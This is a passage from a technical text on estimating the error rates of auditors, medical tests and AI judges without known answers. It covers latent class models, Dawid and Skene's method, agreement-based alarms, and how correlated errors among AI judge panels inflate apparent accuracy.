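For Elena and Farid, these rates would be six out of seven (86%) and zero out of three. "Positive" here means that the policy grants a permission, so these are not the auditor's recall and false positive rate. "True" means only that the policy agrees with the existing data.

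The true positive rate was at least 80% in most cases, except for policies learned from Amazon's access logs. Those logs covered only about 7% of possible requests, and the policies still granted at least 40% of the held-out requests they should have granted. The false positive rate was always below 5%, but the researchers had considered only policies that met this limit.

A true positive rate of 80% may be good enough for drafting a new policy, but it would be poor for auditing. Suppose the 100,000 records in the running example are permissions that employees hold, and the auditor flags every one that a policy with that rate would deny. It would flag 20,000 permissions, and even if those included all 500 violations, its precision would be only 2.5%. Cotrini and colleagues say these algorithms are not meant to replace administrators, who still need to review the results.

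### Asking the administrators

A more direct test is to show the reported errors to the people responsible for the permissions. Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg did this in *Baaz*, with a system that compares permissions with existing groups, such as email lists. If a folder is open to everyone in human resources and one person from facilities, the system flags that person's access. It also looks for small differences between the permissions on similar folders, and reports permissions that seem to be missing.

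The administrators and file owners sorted the reports into three categories. "Valid" meant somebody should change the permission, and "invalid" meant the report was wrong. An "intentional exception" was unusual but legitimate, such as when an employee who had changed jobs still needed some old documents during the handover. Such an exception can become an error once the handover ends.

| What the system checked | Reports | Valid | Intentional exceptions | Invalid | Precision |
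|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 39 | 25 | 1 | 13 | 64% |
| Internal web pages | 16 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 44% |
| Email lists | 51 | 12 | 5 | 34 | 24% |

If intentional exceptions counted as correct, precision would be 67%, 50% and 33%. The 25 valid reports about the file server covered only 18 separate problems, because the system's two methods found seven of the same problems.

For the email lists, the system used groups made up of a manager and the people who reported to that manager. Das and colleagues attribute the many invalid reports to how rigid these groups were. The email lists had also been the standard of comparison for the file server, so the 12 valid reports also show that this standard contained errors.

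The researchers estimated recall by checking 276 folders on the file server by hand over two days and asking each folder's owner whether anybody should lose or gain access. The system had found 18 problems and this check turned up five that it had missed, so its recall was 18 out of 23, or 78%. The true figure could be lower, since the owners may have overlooked some problems too.

### Comparing predictions with later accesses

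A tester can also check predictions of missing permissions against what people later try to access. *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011) used records of 10,911 attempts by 29 people to open 25 doors with their phones. The system looked for patterns, such as people who use a certain office also using a certain lab, and predicted who else would need access. The researchers replayed the records in order, so that each prediction used only earlier events.

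With one reasonable choice of settings, the system predicted 48% of the accesses that people later made. The researchers also asked the people in charge of each door whom they would be willing to let in, and the system predicted 58% of those permissions. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulation used the intended permissions to tell the system which of its earlier predictions had been right.

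The best setting also differed between the two answer keys. As Bauer and colleagues required stronger patterns, the predictions agreed more with what the owners would allow, while agreement with later accesses rose and then fell. Later accesses are an incomplete answer key, because somebody may be entitled to open a door and never try. The owners' answers can include too much, because an owner may be willing to let in somebody who doesn't need to enter.

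Neither comparison would work well for excess permissions. If David opens patient files every week, the log shows that he uses his access, but not that he should have it.

### When the error becomes the rule

Suppose somebody at the hospital wrongly gave the whole finance team access to patient files, so that Carla and Farid have it as well as David. The algorithm would include patient files in the finance role. It would predict Farid's permissions perfectly, and its only wrong prediction would still be Elena's access to invoices.

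| | Only David has wrongful access | The whole finance team has it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on training users | 5% | 0% |
| Error on held-out users | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful permissions to patient files | 1 | 3 |
| Number of these that the auditor flags | 1 | 0 |

The auditor has gone from catching the only such violation to missing all three, but the held-out test gives the same result. A low error shows that the auditor has found a stable pattern in the data, and that pattern can be a mistake that affects a whole team.

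This also happened on the file server that Das and colleagues studied. Three of the five problems the system missed each involved two of the three people in a group. No email list matched the group, and the system assumed that large differences were not errors. Das and colleagues say their system checks for "consistent" access, not "correct" access.

Holding out more users would not reveal widespread errors, because those users would have the same wrongful permissions. People can look for such errors by reviewing the roles as well as the exceptions. In the Americas firewall data, users held 105,205 permissions, which the recommended algorithm summarised in 139 roles. Somebody who read that the hospital's finance role included patient files might well ask why.

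Fewer and simpler roles help here, since people have to read them. Reviewers also need something other than current practice to compare the roles with, such as a written policy. None of the organisations that Das and colleagues studied had one readily available.

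## Estimating accuracy from agreement among several detectors

An analyst can also compare an auditor with a second one, preferably built differently. When several detectors examine the same records, their agreements and disagreements help show how often each is wrong. Under one strong assumption, the analyst can calculate every detector's error rates without anyone judging any records. This would cover even the 600 flags in the running example that nobody can check.

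That assumption is conditional independence, which capture-recapture also relies on. Here it means that detectors miss the same violation, or wrongly flag the same clean record, only as often as chance would predict. If two such detectors flag the same records much more often than chance, it must be because both respond to whether a record contains a violation. A latent class model is a statistical model that infers this unobserved truth from the pattern of verdicts.

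### Counting equations and unknowns

Two detectors can produce four patterns on a record: both flag it, only detector 1 does, only detector 2 does, or neither does. The shares of the four patterns add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the base rate and each detector's sensitivity and specificity. A third detector adds two unknowns but raises the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

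| Design | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 3 |
| Two detectors | 3 | 5 |
| Three detectors | 7 | 7 |
| Two detectors, two groups of records with different base rates | 6 | 6 |
| Two detectors, three groups with different base rates | 9 | 7 |

Hui and Walter worked out the two-group design for medical tests in 1980, as Lewis and Torgerson explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012). *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* used the three-group version for two COVID-19 tests, dividing people into those with symptoms, those exposed to the virus, and others.

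An analyst can also reduce the number of unknowns by assuming values for some of them. Capture-recapture, which uses two detectors, assumes that neither raises false flags. This leaves three unknowns to estimate from three numbers.

Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Conjoint measurement of disorder prevalence, test sensitivity, and test specificity* (Erdfelder and Moshagen, 2013) criticised a model used for disorders such as dementia on these grounds. The three-detector case has exactly two answers, as the solution below shows.

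### Solving for three detectors

Violations in the running example are too rare for a clear illustration, so suppose three detectors examine a different set of 10,000 records, 3,000 of which contain a violation. Their sensitivities are 80%, 70% and 90%, and their specificities are 90%, 95% and 80%. The table below shows the expected counts if their errors are independent. The analyst sees only the middle column.

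| Flagged by | Records | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,519 | 1,512 |
| 1 and 2 only | 196 | 168 |
| 1 and 3 only | 781 | 648 |
| 2 and 3 only | 441 | 378 |
| 1 only | 604 | 72 |
| 2 only | 294 | 42 |
| 3 only | 1,359 | 162 |
| None | 4,806 | 18 |

The analyst starts with how often each pair agrees. Detector 1 flags 31% of the records and detector 2 flags 24.5%. If their flags were unrelated, they would both flag the same record about 7.6% of the time, but they do so 17.15% of the time. The difference, 0.0956, is their covariance. The covariance is 0.1029 for detectors 1 and 3, and 0.0956 for detectors 2 and 3.

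To connect these numbers to the error rates, let p be the base rate and let

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is the gap between a detector's flag rate on violations and its flag rate on clean records. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags at random. The detector's flag rate is (1 − p)J above its overall average on violations, and pJ below it on clean records. Independence allows the analyst to multiply these deviations within each group, so

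covariance of 1 and 2 = p × (1 − p)J₁ × (1 − p)J₂ + (1 − p) × pJ₁ × pJ₂ = p(1 − p)J₁J₂.

The three covariances depend on four quantities: p and the three Js. The missing equation comes from all three detectors together. For each record, the analyst scores a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, subtracts each detector's overall flag rate, and multiplies the three results. The average over all records is the third central moment, here 0.0268. By the same reasoning as before,

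third moment = p(1 − p)³J₁J₂J₃ − (1 − p)p³J₁J₂J₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)J₁J₂J₃.

Squaring the third moment and dividing by the product of the three covariances eliminates the Js:

R = (third moment)² ÷ (product of covariances) = (1 − 2p)² ÷ p(1 − p) = 0.762.

Because (1 − 2p)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), it follows that p(1 − p) = 1 ÷ (R + 4) = 0.21. The base rate is therefore 30% or 70%. Take 30% for now. The covariances then give each J, for example

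J₁² = (covariance of 1 and 2 × covariance of 1 and 3) ÷ (covariance of 2 and 3 × 0.21) = 0.49,

so J₁ is 0.7. If q is the detector's overall flag rate, the rest is simple arithmetic:

sensitivity = q + (1 − p)J
specificity = 1 − q + pJ
precision = p × sensitivity ÷ q.

| Detector | Flag rate | J | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.70 | 80% | 90% | 77% |
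| 2 | 24.5% | 0.65 | 70% | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.70 | 90% | 80% | 66% |

These are the true values, obtained without anyone looking at a record. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extended this approach to any larger number of detectors. They proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of records grows, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

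### Why the detectors must be better than chance

The other solution, with a base rate of 70%, fits all eight counts equally well. It swaps the violations and the clean records. Detector 1 would then catch only 10% of violations and flag 80% of clean records, and its precision would be 23% instead of 77%. From the counts, we can infer that there are two groups of records but not which group contains the violations.

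Jaffe and colleagues choose between the solutions by assuming that more than half of the detectors are better than chance, meaning that J is above zero. A single detector that is worse than chance then does no harm, because it can be identified by the negative correlation between its flags and the others'. An organisation that knows violations make up less than half of its records can also rule out the mirror solution. One that doesn't know this can check a few of the records that all three detectors flagged, since nearly all of them are violations under one solution and nearly all are clean under the other.

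If one detector flags at random, its J is zero. Its covariances with the others are then zero too, so the formula for the others' Js divides zero by zero. A detector only slightly better than chance makes the estimates unstable. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, calls points where a detector's J is zero "blind spots", because even a slight correlation between errors can cause large mistakes near them.

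### A test with known answers

In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) tried the three-detector solution on 20,000 US census records whose true labels were known. Three small neural networks predicted whether each person had a job. To make their errors nearly independent, Corrada-Emmanuel trained the networks on different people and gave each network a different set of three facts about each person, such as marital status or citizenship. The less common label applied to 2,000 of the records. The table compares the solution with a simpler method that treats the majority vote as the truth.

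| | Truth | Three-detector solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10.0% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| Precision of network 1 | 35% | 31% | 62% |
| Precision of network 2 | 18% | 17% | 45% |
| Precision of network 3 | 21% | 20% | 46% |

The majority vote estimated every network's precision at roughly twice its true value because it counted each flag that two networks shared as correct, but most records that exactly two networks flagged did not have the label. The solution's largest error in this test was in estimating network 3's sensitivity at 75% when it was actually 69%.

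These conditions were favourable because Corrada-Emmanuel searched through about 100 ways of dividing the facts to find a suitable one. An organisation that buys three auditors usually cannot choose what each learned from.

When its assumption fails, the solution sometimes produces an impossible result, such as a sensitivity above 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel also treats an irrational result as a warning, since every true rate is a ratio of two whole numbers. This second warning has little practical use, because chance variation would nearly always produce irrational results, even from detectors with no tendency to make the same mistakes.

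### Two groups with different base rates

With only two detectors, a second group of records can take the place of the third detector. Suppose detectors 1 and 2 also examine a group in which 10% of records contain a violation. Detector 1 now flags 17% of records instead of 31%, and detector 2 flags 11.5% instead of 24.5%. If their error rates haven't changed, the drop in each flag rate must equal the drop in the base rate multiplied by J:

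14 points = 20 points × 0.70
13 points = 20 points × 0.65.

The analyst doesn't yet know that the base rates differ by 20 points. But dividing the product of the two drops by the detectors' covariance in each group gives two equations whose only unknowns are the two base rates. The base rates are then either 30% and 10% or the mirror image, 70% and 90%.

If the two groups had the same base rate, neither detector's flag rate would change between them, and the second group would only repeat the first group's three equations. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can also perform very poorly when the base rates are similar.

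Using very different groups can violate the method's assumption that each detector has the same error rates in both. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population as well as on the test. An auditor may easily find violations in a department where they are common and blatant, but miss most of them in one where they are rare and well hidden. The method would then attribute part of that difference to the base rates.

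### Dawid and Skene's iteration

The best-known method for this problem is from 1979, when Dawid and Skene used it to estimate the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients. It doesn't solve the equations directly. It starts with a guess about each record and improves the guess in rounds:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate the base rate and each detector's error rates.
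3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each record contains a violation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In the example with 10,000 records, majority vote marks 2,937 as violations. Detector 1 flagged 2,496 of these, so its estimated sensitivity is 85%. Only detectors 1 and 3 flagged 781 of the records. Majority vote counted all 781 as violations, but step 3 lowers the probability that each is a violation to 85%, because detector 2 did not flag them and detector 3 raises many false flags. Detector 1's estimated sensitivity falls to 82% after one more round, then moves slowly towards the true 80%.

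The method also estimates the probability that each flag is right. For the 1,359 records that only detector 3 flagged, the probability converges to about 12%. An organisation could use these probabilities to decide which flags justify an expensive investigation.

Each round either raises the probability of the observed verdicts under the estimated rates or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at rates that are better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found that majority vote can be a poor starting point. They suggest starting from a vote that weights each detector based on the covariances, which are larger for detectors with a higher J. This led to better results in their tests.

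The method also needs enough records to estimate each detector's error rates. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) used it to combine ratings from five AI judges. On 1,600 news summaries, the combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.555 with people's ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average of the judges. With 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared (0.529 against 0.526), and with 50 translations the method did slightly worse than the average. A judge that uses a five-point scale has 25 combinations of true and reported rating to estimate, and with 50 items most combinations have few or no examples. A detector that only flags or doesn't flag has far fewer error rates to estimate, but if violations are rare, there may still be very few records for estimating its sensitivity.

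### What agreement rates add

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, looked for a method that did not depend entirely on independence. They used agreement rates, the share of items on which detectors give the same verdict. Two detectors that answer yes or no agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong. Detectors 1 and 2 in the example have error rates of 13% and 12.5%, both are wrong on 2.15% of records, and they agree on 78.8%.

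This equation holds no matter how correlated the detectors' errors are. But three detectors give only three pairwise agreement rates for six unknowns, so the equations alone cannot determine the error rates. Platanios and colleagues therefore relaxed the assumption that errors are independent and searched for error rates that fit the agreement rates. On two real data sets, their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

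*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version that adds logical constraints between categories. For example, if a detector puts one payment in two mutually exclusive categories, it must be wrong about at least one. An auditor that checks several related rules could provide many such constraints.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) points out a mistake in the 2014 formula for detectors whose errors are independent. The formula assumes that e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, which is 1.6% in the example, but e₁₂ is actually 2.15%. The errors are independent among violations and among clean records separately, so the overall error rates don't generally multiply. The effect is modest here. The formula gives error rates of 11.8%, 12.3% and 18.6%, while the true rates are 13%, 12.5% and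 17%.

For an auditor of rare violations, a bigger limitation is that an overall error rate, like plain accuracy, reveals little about precision or recall.

### Logical alarms

If two judges answer the same question differently, they cannot both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this observation to build an alarm that requires no assumption about independence. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge reach that minimum.

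*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates the idea with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two AI replies and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The benchmark's creators and GPT-4 each judged these comparisons. Suppose the user requires each judge to be right more than two-thirds of the time on each type of answer.

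| | Reply A | Reply B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts by the creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Verdicts by GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Most that the answer key could contain | 5 | 14 | 4 |

GPT-4 chose reply A only four times. If A were the right answer six or more times, GPT-4 could not have been right on more than two-thirds of those comparisons, so A can be the right answer at most five times. By the same reasoning, B can be the right answer at most 14 times, because the creators chose it ten times, and a tie at most four times, because GPT-4 chose it three times. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons. Therefore, at least one of GPT-4 and the creators must have been right on two-thirds or less of the comparisons for which A, B or a tie was the right answer.

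Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stronger result, that the alarm goes off when the requirement is only 50%. A follow-up paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), puts the threshold at 46%. The counts don't support either figure. If the answer key contained three As, 18 Bs and four ties, both could have been right more than half the time on every type of answer. The correct threshold is two-thirds.

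The alarm would have been justified at that threshold. The creators were right on 25% of the As, 64% of the Bs and 57% of the ties, judged against the votes of other human experts. GPT-4 was right on 50%, 86% and 14%, respectively.

The alarm is easier to apply to yes-or-no verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj asked three AI models to mark another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large called 27 answers wrong and GPT-4 Turbo called 234 wrong. If Mistral Large caught more than half of the wrong answers, there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 47 answers, so if it recognised more than half of the right ones, there were fewer than 94 right answers and therefore more than 187 wrong ones. These cannot both be true, so at least one of the two models misjudged at least half of the right answers or at least half of the wrong ones.

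The alarm cannot show which judge is at fault. In this case both were. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 right ones. Outside information can sometimes show which judge failed. Anyone who knew that at least 54 answers were wrong could have concluded that Mistral Large had failed, without knowing which ones were wrong.

The alarm also does not go off when all the judges make the same mistake. If a second auditor flagged the same 1,000 records as the auditor in the running example, their findings would be consistent with both being perfectly accurate, although 600 of the flags are false. Even when judges disagree, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that they are accurate. The third model, Claude Haiku, met the 50% requirement on the arithmetic answers, but comparing it with either of the failing models did not set off the alarm.

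Comparing verdicts record by record makes the alarm more sensitive than comparing totals. Suppose two auditors each flag 1,000 of the 100,000 records but share only 300 flags, and the organisation requires both precision and recall of at least 80%. If both auditors met the recall requirement, their flags would overlap on at least 60% of the violations. Since they share only 300 flags, there could then be at most 500 violations, and each auditor's precision could be at most 50%. At least one auditor must therefore fail the requirement. Comparing totals would not have revealed this, because both auditors raised the same number of flags.

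An alarm may also mean that the question has no settled answer. Human experts on MT-Bench agree only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should report the highest accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

### When violations are rare

All the methods that estimate error rates need enough violations to work with. Suppose the three detectors with 10,000 records keep the same error rates, but the base rate falls from 30% to 0.5%, as in the running example. The covariance of detectors 1 and 2 drops from 0.0956 to 0.0023, and its standard error, by a formula from Parisi and colleagues, rises from about 2% of its value to about 35%. Only 50 of the records are now violations, and random coincidences among thousands of false flags can easily hide the agreement they produce. To restore the original relative accuracy, the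 organisation would need more than two million records.

Better detectors raise fewer false flags, but their specificity then has to be measured very accurately. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* (Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick, 2018) studied this problem for tests of tuberculosis in cattle, where a false positive can lead to a needless cull. A new test needed a specificity of at least 99.85% to be worthwhile. In simulations with a true specificity of 99.9%, even 50,000 animals were not enough to show with 95% confidence that the test met this standard.

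An organisation can make up for the shortage of violations by including an enriched sample, a group of records in which violations are much more common. For example, it might use complaints or an unrelated risk score to pick 1,000 records, of which about 300 contain a violation. That is as many violations as in 60,000 ordinary records, so estimating recall takes far fewer records with the enriched sample.

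The sample is much less useful for estimating specificity because it contains only about 700 clean records. An auditor with a specificity of 99.4% would wrongly flag about four of them, but could easily flag two or seven by chance. If the analyst estimated the specificity at 99.6% and applied it to all 100,000 records, the auditor's precision would appear to be 60% instead of 40%.

Hui and Walter's design solves this by using both groups. The ordinary records are nearly all clean, so they show how often each detector raises false flags, while the enriched sample shows how often each detector catches violations. Rydevik and colleagues planned their cattle study this way, with one group of animals from disease-free areas and another that had already tested positive.

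The organisation must not use the detectors' own flags to choose the enriched sample, because this can make the detectors' errors depend on one another in the sample even if they are independent in the full set of records. Suppose it kept only records that at least one detector had flagged. A clean record that detectors 1 and 2 had not flagged would then be in the sample only if detector 3 had wrongly flagged it.

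Rydevik and colleagues also recommend a pilot study in which experts establish the truth about a few cases. In their simulations, a pilot made the estimates of specificity more precise, especially when the main study was small. With 1,000 animals, the lower confidence limit for specificity usually fell between 98.9% and 99.5% without the pilot, and between 99.2% and 99.7% with it. An organisation with an AI auditor may be able to use the 400 flags that its reviewers can check as a pilot. However, those flags would have to be typical of the rest, and they cannot show anything about violations that the auditor missed.

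## What happens when detectors make the same mistakes

Suppose three auditors look for duplicate payments in 10,000 records. In 1,000 of the records, a company paid the same supplier twice in one week. Of these, 200 are duplicates and 800 are harmless instalments, but the auditors can't tell them apart. Each auditor flags 90% of the 1,000 records and 1% of the other 9,000, and their errors are otherwise unrelated.

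Fitting a latent class model that assumes independence means looking for two groups of records within which the auditors' flags are unrelated. Here those groups are the records with and without two payments in a week, rather than the records with and without a violation.

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 2% |
| Recall of each auditor | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity of each auditor | 99% | 92% |
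| Precision of each auditor | 91% | 18% |

All three auditors flag 729 of the records. According to the model, each of these is almost certainly a violation, but only 146 are. The model matches the observed counts exactly, so no test of its fit would reveal the error. Adding a fourth auditor with the same weakness wouldn't make the error detectable.

The model fails because the auditors' errors depend on one another. Each auditor flags 8% of all clean records, but 80% of the clean records that another auditor flags.

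### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because many diseases have no perfect test. Tests that look for the same antibody can make the same mistakes, and several different tests may all miss a mild infection. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared errors in people with the disease. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, base rate, accuracy and strength of dependence, and analysed them all as if the four tests were independent.

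The analysis overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, the largest sample, this rate fell to about 5%, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

Analysts often look for dependence between tests by checking how well the fitted model matches the data. In these simulations, the standard checks detected a poor fit in 65% to 74% of data sets. But they pointed to the dependent pair of tests in only 10% to 12% of data sets, and wrongly pointed to the two independent tests in 50% to 65%.

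This happened because the model tends to fit whichever pair of tests agrees most. In one setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so two independent tests would agree on 82% of patients. Dependence raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model nearly matched this figure by distorting its estimates of the error rates. The mismatch therefore appeared in the independent pair, tests 3 and 4, which the model predicted would agree on 79% of patients when they agreed on 82%.

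With only three detectors, there is usually no mismatch to find, because the model can match the data exactly.

Assuming that detectors make errors independently can still be the smaller mistake. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated a culture test, which grows bacteria from a patient's sample, and four blood tests that could share errors. The culture test rarely gave false positives but missed 35% of infections.

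One analysis treated the culture test as perfect, so when a blood test correctly detected an infection that the culture had missed, the analysis counted the result as a false positive. It therefore underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Another analysis assumed that the tests' errors were independent. Its intervals for the blood tests' specificity contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when the blood tests shared errors. But when the blood tests shared errors among infected patients, its intervals for the culture test's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time.

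Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, even when the tests are dependent. Using one expert or one strong model as the answer key for an AI auditor would be equivalent to treating the culture test as perfect. But the simulation included a test whose errors were unrelated to the others', and a panel of similar AI models may not include a member like that. In the example with instalments, assuming independence made precision look five times as high as it was.

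The choice of assumption also affects results from real patients. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. All five tests were positive in 69 patients, but the independence model predicted 49. The estimated sensitivity of the culture test ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which tests the model allowed to share errors and in which patients.

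### Adding dependence to the model

If analysts know which tests share errors, they can account for this in the model. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tried a model with an extra term for each dependent pair of tests. When they specified the right pairs, its estimates were generally much less biased than those of the independence model, although some bias remained with samples of 2,000.

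Analysts often don't know which pairs to include, so the researchers tried including every pair with shrinkage priors, which pull each extra term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only in people with the disease and the researchers limited the extra terms to that group.

In the hardest case, four of five tests shared errors both in people with the disease and in people without it. With samples of 2,000, the method correctly identified only 13% to 15% of these dependencies. With samples of 5,000, about half of the analyses did not converge on an answer.

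Counting equations and unknowns shows why. Five tests give 31 independent equations. The base rate and the tests' error rates are 11 unknowns, and a dependence term for each of the ten pairs of tests in both groups adds 20 more, so there are as many unknowns as equations. AI auditors probably resemble this hardest case, because they may miss the same subtle violations and wrongly flag the same harmless records.

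### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

A formula from survey sampling converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

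effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (k − 1) × r. If r is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if r is 1, they are worth one.

Kohli found a mean correlation of 0.391 among the nine judges, so together they were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

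The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, although independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake.

Alternatives to the majority vote hardly improved accuracy. Across four collections of items, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that judges err independently, was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly less than the majority vote.

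Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. When people disagree about an item, several models may choose the same reasonable answer and all count as wrong. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two replies. Their main panel of ten judges, which used five small open-weight models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The study did not establish why the stronger models'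 errors were so correlated.

Ignoring shared errors can make weak evidence look conclusive. In one test, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons and checked whether the ten judges significantly preferred one set of replies. In 28% of the samples, the preference was significant only if they counted every judge's vote as independent evidence.

A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six stronger ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

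The number of effective votes can rise as a panel gets worse. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key for 20% of the comparisons, chosen so that judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The panel's effective votes, calculated from the correlation between its votes, rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although its majority decisions became less reliable. This can happen because errors concentrated in one group of judges can lower the average correlation across the whole panel.

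### Shared false flags when violations are rare

When violations are rare, even a small correlation between errors can matter. Suppose a second auditor examines the 100,000 records in the running example. Like the original auditor, it has a recall of 80% and raises 600 false flags. If the two auditors find violations independently, they will both flag about 320 of the 500 violations. The number of false flags they share depends on how strongly their errors on clean records are correlated.

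| Correlation on clean records | False flags from both auditors | Precision of flags from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 33 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 123 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 302 | 51% |
| 1 | 600 | 35% |

At a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives two auditors 1.9 effective votes, but they share about nine times as many false flags as independent auditors would. If they share all their false flags, requiring both to agree lowers precision from 40% to 35%, because it removes some correct flags and no false ones.

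### Asking one model several times

Asking the same model repeatedly is a cheaper way to collect several verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompt conditions.

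The correlation between repeated verdicts was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the 150 answers from a collection in which half the answers were right and half were wrong. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, by the same formula as before.

The researchers then fitted a latent class model that treated the ten verdicts as independent. They tested it in 42 settings, one for each combination of model, prompt condition and collection of answers. In all 42, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts) missed the true value, and it underestimated the total error rate. Such a model will almost certainly classify a wrong answer as right if a judge accepts it ten times out of ten.

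Zhang and Martinez propose giving each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. This adds one unknown, the correlation between verdicts on the same item. On the balanced collection, the new model's 95% intervals for the base rate and the false acceptance rate contained the true value 90% of the time.

The method generally needs at least five verdicts per item. It also relies on the assumed shape of the distribution, because ten acceptances of a wrong answer look just like ten acceptances of a right one. Zhang and Martinez found that it identified right and wrong answers best when the judge accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones.

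### Why verdicts alone cannot determine the base rate

Each of these remedies replaces the independence assumption with another one. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that analysts need some assumption, because without outside information about the detectors' errors, any base rate from 0% to 100% fits any set of verdicts.

The proof is short. Let θ be the base rate, and let p(u) be the share of all records with a particular pattern of verdicts u, such as "flagged by detectors 1 and 3 only". Let q₁(u) be the share of violations with that pattern, and q₀(u) the share of clean records with it. Then

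p(u) = θ × q₁(u) + (1 − θ) × q₀(u).

Now suppose q₁ and q₀ both equal p. The right-hand side becomes θ × p(u) + (1 − θ) × p(u), which equals p(u) for every value of θ. The data therefore fit every base rate equally well.

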